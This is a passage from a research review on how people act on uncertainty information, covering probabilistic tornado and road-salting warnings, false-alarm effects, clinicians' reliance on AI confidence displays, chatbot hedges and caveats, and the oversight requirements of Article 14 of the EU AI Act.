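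*The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) found a similar pattern. An American tornado warning gives everyone inside a mapped area the same message. When the researchers drew the boundary at a 10% chance of a tornado, adding probabilities led to more correct decisions about taking shelter where the chance was high but fewer where it was low, so people did no better overall. When the boundary was at about 30%, adding probabilities improved decisions overall.

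This matters for an AI that reports a small chance of something serious. In the earlier example, a person with a red rash should see a doctor if the chance of Lyme disease is above 2%. These experiments suggest that many people would find a 5% chance reassuring.

### Trust after false alarms

The recommendation's many false alarms may explain why people stopped following it. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) examined this with another version of the salting game. In LeClerc's account, the penalty was $5,000, so salting was worth the cost when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The analysis covered 354 students. All but a comparison group received recommendations, and the chance of freezing that triggered one varied. Half of those who received recommendations also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage.

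| Recommends salt when the chance is at least | Nights with that advice, out of 60 | False alarms | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

People who saw only a temperature spent $1,084 a night, so a system that recommended salt on 56 of 60 nights was no better than no recommendation.

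Raising the probability threshold for issuing a warning from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance, although some researchers have proposed that forecasters warn less often so that people take the remaining warnings more seriously. Keeping the threshold at 20% but also stating the probability saved $59 a night and made people follow the advice more often.

The evidence that percentages preserve trust is weaker. Across all four thresholds, percentages raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74 on a six-point scale, but at the 20% threshold alone the difference could be due to chance. The decisions were not very good either. Salting every night without reading a forecast would have cost $1,000, only $9 more than the best group in the table spent, while the best policy would have cost $920.

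Outside the laboratory, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* links a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms to between 12% and 29% more expected deaths. Historical records can't prove that people died because they had stopped heeding warnings, but the result fits the experiments. The paper also estimates that false alarms and warning times have about equally large effects on casualties, so forecasters couldn't save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to give earlier warnings, or the reverse. AI developers face a similar trade-off, because a model that hedges more often will flag more of its errors but also more of its right answers.

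AI confidence scores may not work as well as these forecasts. LeClerc generated the temperatures from the stated probabilities, so the percentages were accurate by design, and students learned the outcome after every decision. Language models' stated confidence is often much less reliable, and many users never find out whether an answer was right.

### Changing information and little time

In an emergency, information can change while people are deciding. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, gave 489 students 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. Students lost 303 points if they sheltered at the first update and slightly more at each later one. They could wait for more information, but they lost points for waiting from the fourth update onwards. They lost 1,500 points if a tornado caught them.

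People who saw tornado forecasts as percentages understood the risk better, made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than people who saw the standard "watch" and "warning" categories or a colour code. Colours produced the least trust and understanding, and led people to overestimate the chance of a tornado and confuse it with the tornado's severity. But Gulacsik and colleagues also cite a wildfire experiment in which colours led to better decisions under time pressure, while plain text worked better without it. A percentage may therefore be manageable when forecasts keep changing, but less so when someone has only seconds to read it.

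Time pressure also removes one of the main ways a hedge can help. In the experiment on lay medical questions, "I'm not sure" seems to have worked by sending people to a search engine, but someone who has to decide at once has no time to search. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. Lack of time makes checking harder. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, lists time pressure among the circumstances in which clinicians relied on AI too much.

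### Clinicians and the AI's certainty

Few studies have tested how clinicians respond when an AI displays its confidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, found only two. In one, displaying the AI's confidence improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI indicated high confidence. The review suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, as an explanation. Deferring to confident advice lowers accuracy only if some of that advice is wrong, so a hospital should find out how often an AI is right at its highest confidence levels before displaying them.

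The other study looked at advice with low certainty. Adding an explanation helped experts but not non-experts, perhaps because only the experts knew enough to judge whether the explanation made sense.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, on simulated breast-imaging cases. They saw a language model's risk estimates, some right and some wrong. Advanced residents had a median confidence score of 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

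The advanced residents were also much less likely to accept wrong estimates, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If early-stage residents had accepted half of the wrong estimates, advanced residents would have accepted about 8%. With only 20 doctors, that figure is imprecise, and anything from 3% to 23% would fit the data. The study shows that training helps doctors reject a wrong number, but it does not show whether a number is better for them than a hedge in words.

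### Experts who ignore good advice

Experts may resist wrong advice because they resist all advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured dermatologists' resistance to advice with the two ratios described earlier. When the dermatologists started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time (487 of 569).

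Dermatologists abandoned a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time, slightly more often than they accepted a correction. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but that includes coincidental agreement. The study suggests that medical training, the seriousness of the decisions and low trust in the AI may all have contributed. More hedging is unlikely to help people who already reject nine-tenths of the corrections they get.

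*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a milder version of the same problem. Examiners checking the oesophagus for signs of disease disregarded correct AI advice in almost 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust it.

Yet experts can also make serious mistakes by following an AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI, of which category to give it based on how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were right in order to build credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

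| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among more experienced radiologists, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Part of the gap in accuracy between mammograms with right and wrong suggestions exists because the right suggestions helped. Few hospitals would keep using a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases.

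The radiologists may have followed the AI so much more than the dermatologists did because they rated mammograms that already had a suggestion attached, while the dermatologists committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably mattered too. Experts therefore don't have a fixed tendency to rely on AI too much or too little.

Experts also tend to gain less from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit to the less experienced physicians. The people with the most to gain from an AI may therefore be less able than experts to notice its mistakes.

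Practice alone may not teach doctors to correct for a misleading confidence score as quickly as people did in the experiment with coloured dots. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. However, participants only chose whether to give a treatment, which is simpler than real medicine, and they did not know whether anyone had validated the AI.

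There is less evidence from law and finance. The finance experiment on abstention included no bad advice, so it can't show how self-perceived experts would respond to it. The best-known evidence in law is a court case, *Mata v. Avianca*. Biswas and Lin recount that lawyers submitted court rulings an AI had invented, and a US federal court sanctioned them. The case shows that professionals with a lot to lose sometimes fail to check AI output, but not how often.

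### Caveats that protect the provider

The court in that case penalised the lawyers who used the AI. A company that sells AI advice has an interest in keeping responsibility with the user, and a standing caveat such as "AI can make mistakes, so consult a professional" may help it do so.

The cost–loss rule shows why such caveats spread. If adding one costs the company a cent in lost goodwill and saves it $100 in expected claims when the answer is wrong, the caveat is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.01%, which covers almost every answer. The user has different stakes and needs a warning only on answers doubtful enough to check. A caveat on every answer doesn't help them find those. The road-salting advice on 56 nights out of 60 had much the same defect.

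A caveat can also do harm if it makes people discount good advice. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* tested an AI on X-rays from real emergency patients. With its help, inexperienced doctors corrected a wrong diagnosis in 41 of every 1,000 patients and abandoned a right one in 15. If a caveat stopped a third of each kind of change, it would prevent 5 new errors but lose about 14 corrections. It would be worth having only if a new error did at least 2.7 times as much harm as an uncorrected one.

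Liability could also affect how clinicians respond to a specific warning. A doctor who follows an answer marked "low confidence" may find the decision hard to defend if it turns out to be wrong, so the label might lead to extra tests even when the answer is probably right. Overruling an answer marked "95% confident" could also be hard to defend if the answer turns out to be right. In either case, the doctor might act on the label for fear of blame rather than for the patient's benefit. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varied who was responsible for the outcome.

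### Checking in real conversations

Participants in laboratory experiments know that someone is studying their answers. In November 2026, Biswas and Lin published an analysis of chatbot conversations in which users had their own reasons for asking. Biswas and Lin distinguish checking an answer, for example by asking "What is your source?", from challenging it, which means disputing it or offering a correction.

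Hedges made little difference to whether users accepted, checked or challenged an answer. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher after hedged answers than after unhedged ones, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. For example, if users checked 10 unhedged answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 hedged answers per 100 accepted. In conversations about technical problems, hedged answers were followed by slightly more checking and less challenging, which may mean that users treated the uncertainty as something to investigate.

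The chatbot's suggestions to verify an answer had a somewhat stronger link, with both ratios about 23% higher. Refusals had the strongest of these links, but the data don't show whether the model refused because it lacked an answer or because the request seemed harmful. The features of an answer barely predicted what the user did next, with an average AUROC of 0.55. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation did slightly better, at 0.59.

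The answers also gave users little they could check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because a small audit suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were misclassified. Some links may also be missing from the records, so the 1.3% could be too low.

People in the medical experiment searched the internet more often after "I'm not sure", but a chat transcript would miss most of those searches. This may explain why the transcript analysis found only a weak link between hedging and checking. If a user leaves the chat, confirms the answer on another website and returns with a new question, the analysis counts the answer as accepted. It also leaves out anyone who reads an answer, acts on it and never writes back, which may be how many people use a chatbot for an urgent decision.

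The records also can't show that a hedge caused a user to check an answer. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, and users might check those answers anyway. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and the transcripts rarely reveal a user's expertise or how serious a mistake would be. Another AI model labeled the replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checks it missed. The study is good evidence that hedges seldom lead users to challenge the chatbot, but it can't show whether hedges improve decisions.

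### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, or overreliance on the system's output, especially when that output informs a decision that a person makes. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

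Article 14 does not prescribe percentages, hedges or abstentions. A provider could use a confidence display to help meet the requirement that people interpret the output correctly, but might also try to meet the awareness requirement with a general notice. A notice may not be enough, since clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment may have misread deferrals even after confirming what a deferral meant. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the law neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 also does not mention underreliance, although the dermatologists rejected far more correct advice than they accepted.

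None of this applies yet, because an amendment published in July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include AI for employment, education and credit decisions, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
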